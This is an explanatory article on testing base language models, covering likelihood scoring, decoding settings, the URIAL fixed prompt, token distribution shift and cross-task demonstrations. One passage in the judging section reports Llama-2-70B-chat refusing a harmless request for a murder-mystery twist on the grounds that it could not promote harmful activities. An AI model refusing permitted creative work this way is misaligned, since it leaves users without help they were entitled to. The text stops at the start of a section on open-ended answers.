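# Evaluating base language models: URIAL-style prompting and accidental translation in multilingual outputs

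## How a model that only continues text can be tested

A base language model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has not yet been taught to follow instructions. Given a question, it continues the text, possibly with an answer, another question, or the same question in English. This makes base models awkward to test, particularly in languages other than English. Researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to an answer they supply, or they can write the prompt so that an answer is the most likely continuation. URIAL takes the second approach, using a fixed prompt that contains a few example exchanges in an assistant's style. When a model writes freely in other languages, its faults can include accidental translation, in which it slips into English or translates a request without being asked to.

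The chatbots that most people use began as base models and then went through instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and good answers. Some were then also trained on human preferences. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open model for European languages, describes a base model trained on about 4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and translated sentences, then instruction-tuned on about 10.6 million example exchanges.

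Developers test the base model first because they make the expensive decisions early. A team choosing between two collections of Norwegian web text, for example, would want to compare them without building a finished chatbot from each. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which is to train a small model on each collection, test all the models, and keep the data whose model scores best. The study used 26 models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training data, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. It tested every model at 11 checkpoints (copies saved during training), which shows whether the scores are still rising. Developers also test base models to compare them with older ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) compares its new base model with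 two predecessors before reporting any results after further training.

Base scores also show how well a model performs in each language before further training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in many languages, gives the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks absent from the later training: 11.2% in English, 10.8% in Spanish and 1.3% in Swahili. The low Swahili score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it fails to produce an answer in a form that the marking recognises.

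### One question, several continuations

The continuations below are invented, but each could plausibly follow the question "¿Cuál es la capital de Australia?" somewhere on the web.

| Continuation | Where such text occurs |
|---|---|
| La capital de Australia es Canberra. | A quiz with its answers |
| ¿Cuál es la capital de Nueva Zelanda? ¿Y la de Fiyi? | A school worksheet |
| What is the capital of Australia? | A phrasebook, or a file of translated sentence pairs |
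| Publicado por Marta el 3 de mayo · 4 respuestas · Compartir | A forum page, menus included |

Only the sentence naming Canberra would be marked correct, but the training objective does not generally favor it over the other continuations. The English translation is less odd than it looks because the EuroLLM developers deliberately included sentence pairs to and from English in the base model's training text. A model could therefore have learned the fact about Canberra and still produce the worksheet, the translation or the forum menu, so an evaluator who simply reads the output will underrate the model.

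### Likelihood scoring

Likelihood scoring gets round this by never letting the model write. The evaluator supplies the question together with a few candidate answers and computes how probable the model finds each of them as a continuation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation as their testing library, lm-eval, performs it. For a prompt x and an answer a consisting of m tokens:

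log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The software adds each candidate answer to the prompt and passes the combined text through the model once. It reads the probability of each answer token given everything before it, then adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's choice.

Each further token adds a negative number (or at best zero), so the raw total tends to favour short answers. The common remedy is to divide by length:

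length-normalised score = log P(a | x) / m

Some evaluators divide by the number of bytes or characters instead, which removes the dependence on how a particular model cuts words into tokens. Suppose that a model splits "Sídney" into two tokens and "Canberra" into three, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Sídney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token in turn | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.95 |
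| Probability of the whole answer | 0.180 | 0.152 |
| Sum of log probabilities | −1.71 | −1.88 |
| Sum divided by tokens | −0.86 | −0.63 |
| Sum divided by bytes | −0.245 | −0.235 |

The higher score is the one nearer zero. The same model gets the question wrong without normalisation and right with either kind. The margin is small when normalising by bytes, partly because the accented í takes up two bytes. Another variant subtracts the answer's log probability without the question, to compensate for answers that are common in any context, as Sydney presumably is.

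The evaluator must also decide what the candidates are. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the candidates are the full answer texts, as in the example. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the candidates are the letters. This is harder for a weak base model, which has to connect each letter with the text beside it. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 38.0% for the older base model GPT-NeoX-20B in the cloze format and 26.6% with letters, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Mistral-7B did better with letters, rising from 50.1% to 72.4%. Such choices can decide a comparison. Qian and colleagues found that the ranking of six Norwegian models largely reversed between two set-ups.

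The same arithmetic can be used in tests that don't ask a question. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) applies it to pairs of sentences, one correct and one faulty, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. DeepSeek-AI also compared its base models by bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts documents held back from training. Lower values are better.

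### Open-ended generation

In open-ended generation, the model writes its own answer, so the prompt has to make an answer the likely continuation. The simplest way is to use a question-and-answer template. For the Spanish example, the prompt would read "Pregunta: ¿Cuál es la capital de Australia?" and end with "Respuesta:" on a new line. Text in this format mostly comes from quizzes and FAQs, where an answer follows.

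The language of the template matters too. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) tried several templates on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They scored a fixed set of answer words by likelihood. On Chinese sentences, their base model reached 48.5% with an English template and 33.5%, about chance, with a Chinese template written by a native speaker. On Spanish sentences, it reached 37.5% with the English template and 46.2% with a native speaker's Spanish template.

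After answering, a base model is quite likely to keep writing, perhaps with a new "Pregunta:" and an answer to it. The evaluator therefore sets a stop string, such as a line break or "Pregunta:", and the software ends the output when that string appears. The choice needs care because stopping at the first line break will cut short any answer that needs a list or a second paragraph.

Decoding settings determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "Respuesta:" the model gives "La" a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and the English word "The" 0.1.

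- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token, here "La", and so gives the same output every time.
- **Sampling at temperature 1** draws tokens according to their probabilities. One answer in ten would begin in English.
- **A lower temperature** sharpens the distribution. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three tokens get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.
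- **Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. With p = 0.8 it would keep "La" and "Canberra" and discard "The".

The decoding settings alone could change the share of answers that start in English from one in ten to none. Researchers have not agreed on which settings are best. On Norwegian generation tasks, Qian and colleagues judged settings by how steadily scores changed with training and how clearly they differed from chance. Sampling at temperature 1 beat greedy decoding in 64% of their comparisons, but the best complete set-up used greedy decoding.

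Marking is the other difficulty. The same answer can be worded in many ways, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test. Where a reference answer exists, the software can look for a match. Requiring an exact match with "Canberra" would reject "La capital es Canberra", so evaluators usually extract the answer first with a search pattern, and the result then depends partly on that pattern.

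Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested models on *URDUMMLU*, a set of 26,389 multiple-choice questions in Urdu, and counted any output without a recognisable choice as wrong. BLOOMZ-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, scored 28.7% with instructions in English and 7.4% on the same questions with instructions in Urdu. The share of unreadable outputs was 6.5% with the English instructions and 74.2% with the Urdu ones. A score well below guessing reflects the form of the output more than the model's knowledge.

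Longer answers have to be read before they can be graded. People can do this, but it takes time and money, so many evaluators use a judge model, a second language model that grades the answer against stated criteria. Judge models are attractive for small languages. Luxembourgish, for example, had no standard test of instruction following, so *LuxInstruct* (2025) used 50 requests checked by hand and had three judge models grade the answers for clarity, coherence, fluency and relevance.

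It is less clear how far such grades can be trusted outside English. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges in English, Spanish and Basque and found that their correlation with the reference grades was 0.73 with one way of preparing the judge's training data and 0.56 with another. Judges also did better when their instructions stayed in English.

### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

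A prompt that contains only the task, like the Spanish template above, is zero-shot. A few-shot prompt also includes demonstrations, which are example requests with their answers, before the real request. A two-shot version of the template might first give the capitals of Peru and Japan in the same layout. The demonstrations change what the model writes without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Two demonstrations can be enough for the model to respond with a short answer in Spanish.

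*Global PIQA* (2025), a good example of current multilingual practice, tests everyday common sense in 141 language varieties and had more than 350 contributing researchers. Its main part has 100 items per variety, each with a prompt and two possible solutions. For base models, the organisers prescribe likelihood scoring in the cloze format, normalised by bytes. Instruction-tuned models instead get a written request and up to 2,048 tokens in which to reply, and software matches the reply against the correct option. The organisers recommend this generation procedure for most purposes because the cloze format can be difficult for base models without demonstrations. Scores from the two procedures are not directly comparable, so the benchmark cannot easily show how much instruction tuning improved a given model.

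Demonstrations matter most where the format is unfamiliar. *Global PIQA* takes its design from PIQA, an English test with two options per question. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports PIQA scores for base models answering by letter. Llama-3.2-3B scored 54.2% with no demonstrations, 69.8% with one and 74.4% with two, and ten brought no further gain. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B stayed close to 50% throughout. Demonstrations seem to help a model answer by letter only if it already has the ability to do so. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cloze format because base models typically need examples before they will give option letters. Across the wider range of tests in Qian and colleagues, five demonstrations gave a more informative score than none in 70% of comparisons.

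Developers do let base models write answers when the prompt includes enough demonstrations. DeepSeek-AI used eight for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and five for MultiLoKo, a multilingual knowledge test graded by a judge model. In ordinary few-shot testing, the demonstrations are solved examples of the same task. They help the model with both the task and the format, and they are hard to choose when requests range from recipes to legal advice. URIAL instead uses the same few example exchanges, on unrelated tasks, for every request.

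### What likelihood scoring cannot show

Biderman and colleagues recommend likelihood scoring for base models and for weak models generally, because it can rank them usefully even when they cannot produce good text. For the same reason, a likelihood score does not show how well a model can write an answer. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested base models on both likelihood scoring and written answers. The multilingual model XGLM-7.5B picked the right ending for 59.9% of short stories, where guessing would give 50%. On the mathematics benchmark MGSM, where it had to write out a solution after eight worked examples, it scored 0.8%. Mathematics is harder than choosing an ending, so the gap does not isolate the effect of writing, but the first score could not have been used to predict the second.

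Likelihood scoring also doesn't test which language a model would answer in. Suppose a model, after the question about Australia, assigns a probability of 0.90 to the English translation of the question, 0.06 to "Canberra" and 0.03 to "Sídney". The method marks the model correct, since "Canberra" is twice as probable as "Sídney", but if the model generated its own text, it would nearly always translate the question instead of answering it. Because the evaluator supplies both candidate answers in Spanish, a model that reliably answers in Spanish and one that rarely does can receive the same score.

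## How URIAL makes a base model answer

URIAL, short for Untuned LLMs (large language models) with Restyled In-context Alignment, is a way to get an assistant's answers from a base model without changing its weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024). (This is a different Lin from the one who tested templates on XNLI.) The evaluator puts the same text, about 1,000 tokens long, before every request.

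### The prompt, part by part

Lin and colleagues adapted the preamble that opens the text from the standard instructions for Llama-2-chat, a tuned model from 2023. They present the rest of the text as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with queries under one heading and answers under another. They describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, ask for detailed answers in an engaging tone, and allow it to decline controversial topics. For a base model, the preamble probably works as a description of the document, and text that begins this way is likely to continue with helpful answers.

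Three demonstrations follow, all in the same layout. Each has one heading for the query and another for the answer, and the text under each heading sits between two rows of three backticks (the mark programmers use to set off a block of code). Here is the whole prompt, paraphrased and shortened, with the Spanish question about Australia as the real request.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
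| Preamble | Conversations with a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, who gives detailed answers and may decline some topics |
| First demonstration | How best to torture a friend who stole money. The answer consists of a greeting, some sympathy, a polite refusal, advice to talk to someone trusted or report the theft, and a reminder that violence is no solution. |
| Second demonstration | How a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer consists of a greeting, six numbered techniques, a reminder to stay within the law, and an offer of more help. |
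| Third demonstration | Some common types of renewable energy. The answer consists of a greeting, five numbered types with a short explanation of each, a closing summary, and an invitation to ask more. |
| Real request | ¿Cuál es la capital de Australia? Below it come the answer heading and the opening backticks, and there the text ends. |

"Restyled" in the method's name refers to the answers. A plain answer to the energy question would list solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal and biomass. The URIAL answer puts each of the five on its own numbered line, with a topic, a colon and some details. Lin and colleagues took this style from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers people tended to prefer. They also restyled the refusal, because a bare "Sorry, I cannot answer this" would have led the model to answer curtly.

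The base model receives all of this as a single document. The same layout appears three times in full, and the fourth instance stops where the answer should start. A school worksheet or a forum menu is an unlikely continuation because nothing like it appears where the earlier answers do. The first token will probably be part of a greeting, since all three earlier answers begin with "Hi!" or "Hello!". The model is then likely to answer the question, using what it learned about Australia in training to produce "Canberra".

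None of the demonstrations is about geography. They are cross-task demonstrations, meaning that their tasks differ from the one being tested. They are also all in English, and an English greeting doesn't suit a Spanish answer, so evaluators working in other languages have to decide whether to translate the prompt.

When the model finishes its answer, it will probably close the backticks, as in the demonstrations, so the closing backticks can serve as the stop string. A later version of the prompt uses rows of three quotation marks instead, perhaps because answers that contain code have their own backticks. The software for that version also stops if the model writes either heading. For a multi-turn conversation, the evaluator adds the earlier exchanges to the prompt as if they were more demonstrations.

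The Allen Institute for AI, where most of the URIAL researchers worked, recommends two versions of the prompt on the project's code page. Both have three demonstrations and about 1,000 tokens, but only one version includes a refusal. An evaluator who reports a URIAL score should name the version, since a refusal in the prompt may make the model more likely to decline a borderline request.

### Simpler prompts and retrieved demonstrations

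Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three other ways of prompting a base model. The simplest was a zero-shot prompt containing only the headings, the backticks and the request, which usually produced some kind of response. Another was plain few-shot prompting, with short, unstyled answers in the demonstrations and no preamble.

The third was to retrieve demonstrations. For each request, software searches a large collection for similar requests and puts those, with their answers, into the prompt. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) had shown a few months before URIAL that this could work well. Han's collection held 9,716 requests, each with an answer from GPT-3.5-turbo. A retrieval model ranked them by similarity to the test request. The software selected demonstrations starting with the most similar, skipping any longer than 500 tokens, until the next one would have taken the total over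 3,000 tokens. An average of 9.4 demonstrations fit per request, and the most similar was placed last, next to the real request.

Han tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model on 300 requests and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Share of comparisons the base model won |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| About 11, picked at random | 62.9% |
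| About 9, picked for similarity | 78.4% |

Roughly three quarters of the improvement came from having any demonstrations, even random ones. Han focused on the remaining quarter and concluded that demonstrations should suit the request. But the gain from random demonstrations also suggested that a carefully written fixed set might work well, and URIAL uses such a set.

Another drawback of retrieval for testing is that the model's behaviour depends on what the search finds. When Han asked the model for a brutal, sweary roast of the user, it sometimes refused politely and sometimes produced insults. Of the five closest matches in the collection, two contained refusals and three contained ordinary replies, and Han suspected that this mixture caused the inconsistency. URIAL puts the same demonstrations before every request, for every model an evaluator wants to compare.

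### Why a fixed prompt can be cached

A fixed prompt also reduces computation. In standard language models, the computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The URIAL text comes first, so its intermediate results are the same whatever request follows. Software can compute these results once, store them in memory (the key-value cache) and load them for each new request.

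The version of the URIAL prompt with three demonstrations has 1,011 tokens. Over 1,000 requests, caching it would reduce the processing of this identical text from about a million tokens to 1,011. Retrieved demonstrations change with each request, so the software has to process them every time, which at Han's limit could mean up to 3 million tokens over the same 1,000 requests.

Even with caching, the prompt adds computation, because the model uses the stored results each time it writes a token. The prompt also takes up about a quarter of the 4,096 tokens that Llama-2 can handle at once. A cache works only with the weights that produced it, so an evaluator who tests 11 checkpoints has to compute it 11 times. That still takes far less computation than instruction-tuning 11 models. Han suggested using this kind of method to follow a base model during training, and so did Lin and colleagues.

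### Token distribution shift

Lin and colleagues chose the style of the answers partly on the basis of an experiment to find where a tuned model's token choices differ from those of its base model. Their method, token distribution shift analysis, has four steps.

1. Give a request q to the tuned model and let it write a full answer by greedy decoding. Call the tokens of the answer o₁, o₂, and so on.
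2. At each position t, give the base model the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
3. Sort all possible next tokens by the probability the base model assigns them, and find the place of the token that the tuned model actually chose. This is its base rank, η:

 ηₜ = rank of oₜ in P_base( · | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

4. Label the position **unshifted** if η = 1, **marginal** if η is 2 or 3, and **shifted** if η is greater than 3.

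A position is unshifted if the base model would have picked the same token as the tuned model, and shifted if it would have been unlikely to. The following invented ranks are for a tuned model that answers the question about Australia in English with "Thank you for asking! The capital of Australia is Canberra."

| Tokens of the tuned model's answer | Base rank | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 212 | Shifted |
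| you, for | 1, 1 | Unshifted |
| asking, ! | 3, 2 | Marginal |
| The, capital, of, Australia, is, Canberra, full stop | 1 each | Unshifted |
| End-of-text marker | 8 | Shifted |

Nine of the 13 positions are unshifted, including those that contain the fact the user wanted. Two are marginal, and the two shifted positions are the polite opening and the point where the answer stops.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in real answers to 1,000 requests, using three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each.

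| Base model | Tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The tokens that often shifted included greetings and thanks ("Hello", "Thank"), connecting words ("However", "Additionally"), words that introduce lists ("Here"), and words that signal refusal or caution ("cannot", "sorry", and the first piece of "Remember"). The three lists that Lin and colleagues published each start with the end-of-text marker, which fits with how base models tend to keep writing after an answer. A few words in the lists, such as "programming" and "develop", are harder to describe as style.

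The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and the two models' probabilities kept converging. In one example, which asked for the smallest breed of dog, the base model could complete a fluent answer naming the Chihuahua when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". URIAL applies this finding by using demonstrations that make such openings likely.

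The base model was given the tuned model's preceding text at every position, so these percentages don't show how it would continue from its own choices. In a 200-token answer from Llama-2-7B-chat, about 45 tokens would not have been the base model's first choice, and a different choice at any one of them could have changed the rest of the answer. For example, a base model that ranks "Canberra" first after "The capital of Australia is" may not have written those opening words itself.

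The same problem affects the language of an answer. Suppose a tuned model answers the Spanish question in Spanish, while the base model would most likely have started with "What", translating the question. "La" would then count as a shifted token. But once "La capital" is in place, the base model would probably predict most of the Spanish words that follow. The analysis would record one shifted token, even though that token determined the language of the whole answer.

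### The original evaluation

To see how well URIAL worked, Lin and colleagues put together Just-Eval (in full, just-eval-instruct), a set of 1,000 requests from existing collections.

| Source | Requests | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 420 | General requests, originally from five older datasets |
| LIMA test set | 300 | Creative writing, open questions, brainstorming |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Writing, reasoning, mathematics, coding and similar tasks |
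| HH-RLHF red-team data | 100 | Attempts to provoke a harmful answer |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | Requests for help with harmful acts |

Just-Eval includes only some of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, leaving out near-duplicates such as recipes for different dishes. GPT-4 labeled about 38% of the requests in Just-Eval as seeking information and 25% as calling for reasoning, and the most common topic label was everyday life.

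GPT-4 graded each answer to the 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, with a short reason for each grade. ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to the 200 harmful requests on the same scale. The overall score is the plain average of the six scores. All models used greedy decoding, and the base models also had a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

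| Model | Prompt or training | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Zero-shot | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain few-shot | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | Three retrieved demonstrations | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Tuned | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
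| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Tuned | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Tuned | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Tuned | 4.86 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 4.80 |

URIAL did much better than the other prompts, and on the two stronger base models it scored higher than the developers' own tuned versions. These results come from 2023 models and judges, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

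More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieved demonstrations comes from the safety score, which makes up a sixth of the average. This is unsurprising, since one of the three demonstrations is a refusal and the preamble permits refusing. The preamble may matter more than it seems to, because when Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B the renewable energy example as its only demonstration, it still scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 for the zero-shot prompt.

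Lin and colleagues concluded that well-written, stylish demonstrations work better than demonstrations retrieved for their similarity to the query. The comparison does not quite establish this, because URIAL's prompt had fixed demonstrations, restyled answers and a preamble, and the retrieval prompt had none of these. A test of retrieved demonstrations with restyled answers and the same preamble would have been more informative.

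The choice of judge is another concern, because the URIAL answers imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and those two models did the grading. On engagement, Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.85 and GPT-4 only 4.61, which suggests that greetings and offers of further help raise scores considerably. The grading could also be lenient. In one published case, the user asked for a fresh twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B-chat refused, saying it couldn't promote harmful activities. The base model with URIAL offered ten ideas, but the last six repeat one sentence with a small change (the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a witness, a suspect, a red herring and so on). GPT-4 gave this list full marks on all five aspects, including depth.

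Human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's reasons, and their own preferences between pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4's 87.8% of the time. Annotators also compared URIAL directly with the tuned models on 100 requests. For Mistral-7B, they preferred the URIAL answer in 20.0% of cases and the tuned model's in 8.9%, and called the other 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. This supports the view that URIAL was at least as good as the tuned models on these requests, though "about equal" describes the result better than "superior".

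More demonstrations did not help much. A version with eight, which added mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and another safety case, raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but slightly lowered its other scores. The choice of demonstrations also seems to matter little. When Lin and colleagues used three different ones with Mistral-7B, its average score went from 4.63 to 4.64. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later found that three random examples from a well-curated dataset could match or beat URIAL's on MT-Bench, and that decoding settings could matter a great deal.

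AI2 has also used URIAL to rank base models against each other. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers out of 10, the overall scores of 11 base models ranged from 3.41 for OLMo-7B to 7.11 for Llama-2-70B, a wide enough spread to be useful for ranking. All 11 did worse on the second question of a conversation than on the first. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 7.49 to 5.86, while GPT-4 stayed at about 9. The URIAL demonstrations are all single exchanges, so they may give a model little help with follow-up questions.

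### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took the small share of shifted tokens and the high scores as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis comes from LIMA, a 2023 study in which Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and got a good assistant. It holds that a base model has already acquired almost all the knowledge and ability it needs, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. ("Alignment" here just means training a model to follow instructions and to suit human preferences.)

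If this is right, testing a base model with URIAL gives a fair preview of the assistant it could become. But the evidence is much stronger for the claim that style changes most than for the claim that nothing else changes. The token counts weight every token equally, even though some tokens affect an answer far more than others. For example, "cannot" near the start of an answer counts as a single stylistic token, but it can determine whether the user gets any help.

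*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) offers some support for the hypothesis. In its experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but wherever it was unsure of the next token, a much smaller tuned model supplied one word. The tests used Just-Eval and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A few of these words were enough to narrow the base model's range of likely continuations to something like a tuned model's. The small model presumably knew less than the large one, so it mostly helped by steering the answers.

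A change of style can still affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of tuning that only restyles a model's output and added it to a base model. The base model tended to answer directly and was sometimes wrong, while the restyled model began with words such as "To find", worked through numbered steps and was correct more consistently. By this account, the base model already had the ability but its score depended on style, so a low score without such an opening would be a poor measure of what a base model can do.

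Tuning can also remove knowledge, which suggests that it changes more than style. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta Platforms, but Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that the name had not changed. They also cite earlier work in which one kind of instruction tuning lowered Llama-13B's MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3. Answer format may account for part of such a drop, but not for the wrong answer about Facebook, which was well formed.

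The hypothesis looks weakest for models trained to reason. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same rank analysis to models trained on reasoning and mathematics, and found that very few tokens had shifted after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Those that had were mostly words for computation and reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied. Lin and colleagues had already found that coding and mathematics were among the open models' weak areas on Just-Eval, with or without tuning, and advised that tuning might still be necessary for both.

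## What demonstrations from other tasks teach, and what the score then measures

URIAL's three demonstrations deal with a friend's theft, a police interview and renewable energy, but they help base models respond to many other kinds of request. They can't be supplying the facts or methods those requests need. The meaning of a URIAL score depends on what they supply instead. The score could reflect what the model learned in pre-training (the training on ordinary text that produces a base model), how well the prompt suits the model, or both.

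### One question, two kinds of demonstration

The question "¿Cuál es la capital de Australia?" can follow either a same-task or a cross-task demonstration. A same-task demonstration could be the question "¿Cuál es la capital de Perú?" with the answer "Lima". A cross-task demonstration could be a film review in English, with an instruction to label it positive or negative and the answer "Negative".

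| What the model could pick up | From the Peru example | From the film review |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer | An answer follows the request | The same |
| Layout | The answer has its own line and heading | The same |
| Style | One word, no greeting | The same |
| Possible answers | Names of capital cities | "Positive" and "Negative" |
| Language of the answer | Spanish | English |

Demonstrations from another task can still teach a model to answer the question and what layout and style to use, but not which answers are possible. A model that copies the demonstrations' answers might reply "Positive" to the question about Australia. The model may also pick up the demonstrations' language, whatever the task is, which helps only if the test question is in the same language.

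### What matters in a same-task demonstration

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested which parts of a same-task demonstration a model uses. They ran six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. In every dataset, the model had to pick a label or one of several options. Prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations.

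In their best-known experiment, they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by no more than about 5 points, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models generally still did better than with no demonstrations, though other changes lowered scores more.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
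|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the label from the input |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned in pre-training which labels suit which inputs, and that the demonstrations conveyed the kind of inputs, labels and layout in the task. Results varied between datasets. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

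A demonstration from another task still pairs a request with an answer, but the inputs and possible answers are different. If these results carry over, a model should usually do better with such a demonstration than with none, but worse than with one from the same task.

### Borrowing a demonstration from another task

Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, found roughly this pattern. They took demonstrations from ten source tasks and test questions from five target tasks. Each prompt had a definition of the source task (d_s), one source example (x_s) with its answer (y_s), a definition of the target task (d_t) and the test question (x_t). The prediction is the most probable answer y after all of that:

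ŷ = argmax p(y | d_s, x_s, y_s, d_t, x_t)

Llama-2-7B's average accuracy over the 50 pairs of tasks rose from 18.4% without a demonstration to 38.1% with one, a relative gain of 107%. Stronger models gained less. Llama-2-13B rose from 47.5% to 56.4%, and GPT-3.5 from 69.8% to 72.0%.

The figures for Llama-2-7B show where such a large gain can come from. The column headings give the source of the single demonstration.

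| Target task | No demonstration | Reading comprehension | Film reviews | Names in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 4.6% | 42.8% | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| SciQ (science) | 8.0% | 64.4% | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4.2% | 31.6% | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| Social-i-QA (social situations) | 41.1% | 49.1% | 39.3% | 39.1% |
| Financial Phrasebank (sentiment) | 34.1% | 53.4% | 65.0% | 0.4% |

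The science and medicine questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Scores of 4% to 8% mean that most outputs did not contain a usable choice. On the medical questions, the film review example raised the score from 4.2% to 23.2%, which is no better than guessing. The model had probably learned only to answer with a letter. On SciQ, the reading comprehension example raised the score to 64.4%, so the model must already have known many of the answers.

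Demonstrations of labeling each word in a sentence were much less useful for judging financial news. After a demonstration with part-of-speech tags, Llama-2-13B answered a question about sentiment with "NNP CD NNP CD", a string of tags. A correct answer could also be marked wrong because of its format. After a true-or-false question about ultraviolet lamps, the same model correctly answered a science question with "fluorescence", but the scoring required the letter D.

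The choice of example within a source task mattered too. For the table, software picked source examples for their similarity in meaning to each test question. Llama-2-7B scored 49.0% on SciQ when its demonstration was a similar true-or-false question, but 10.0% when it was a random one. Random examples from Commonsense-QA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, produced 0% on four of the five target tasks. Adding more source examples did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them.

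Llama-2-7B averaged 45.2% with a single same-task demonstration and 38.1% with cross-task ones. Chatterjee and colleagues also used cross-task prompts to label eight unsolved questions from the target task, chose each label by majority vote across the source tasks, and then used the labeled questions as same-task demonstrations. Llama-2-7B averaged 48.5% with these generated labels and 47.6% with correct ones.

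This result may not apply to URIAL, even though URIAL uses the same demonstrations for every request and so can't match them to the question. The tasks here all required a particular label or letter, and a model that copied the wrong set of options failed outright. URIAL's demonstrations contain only free text, so there are no fixed options to copy.

### Open-ended answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues analyzed the components of URIAL's prompt in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* In one experiment on MT-Bench, they adapted the random-label test to open-ended requests by mixing up the answers in the three demonstrations. The scores are for the first question of each conversation.

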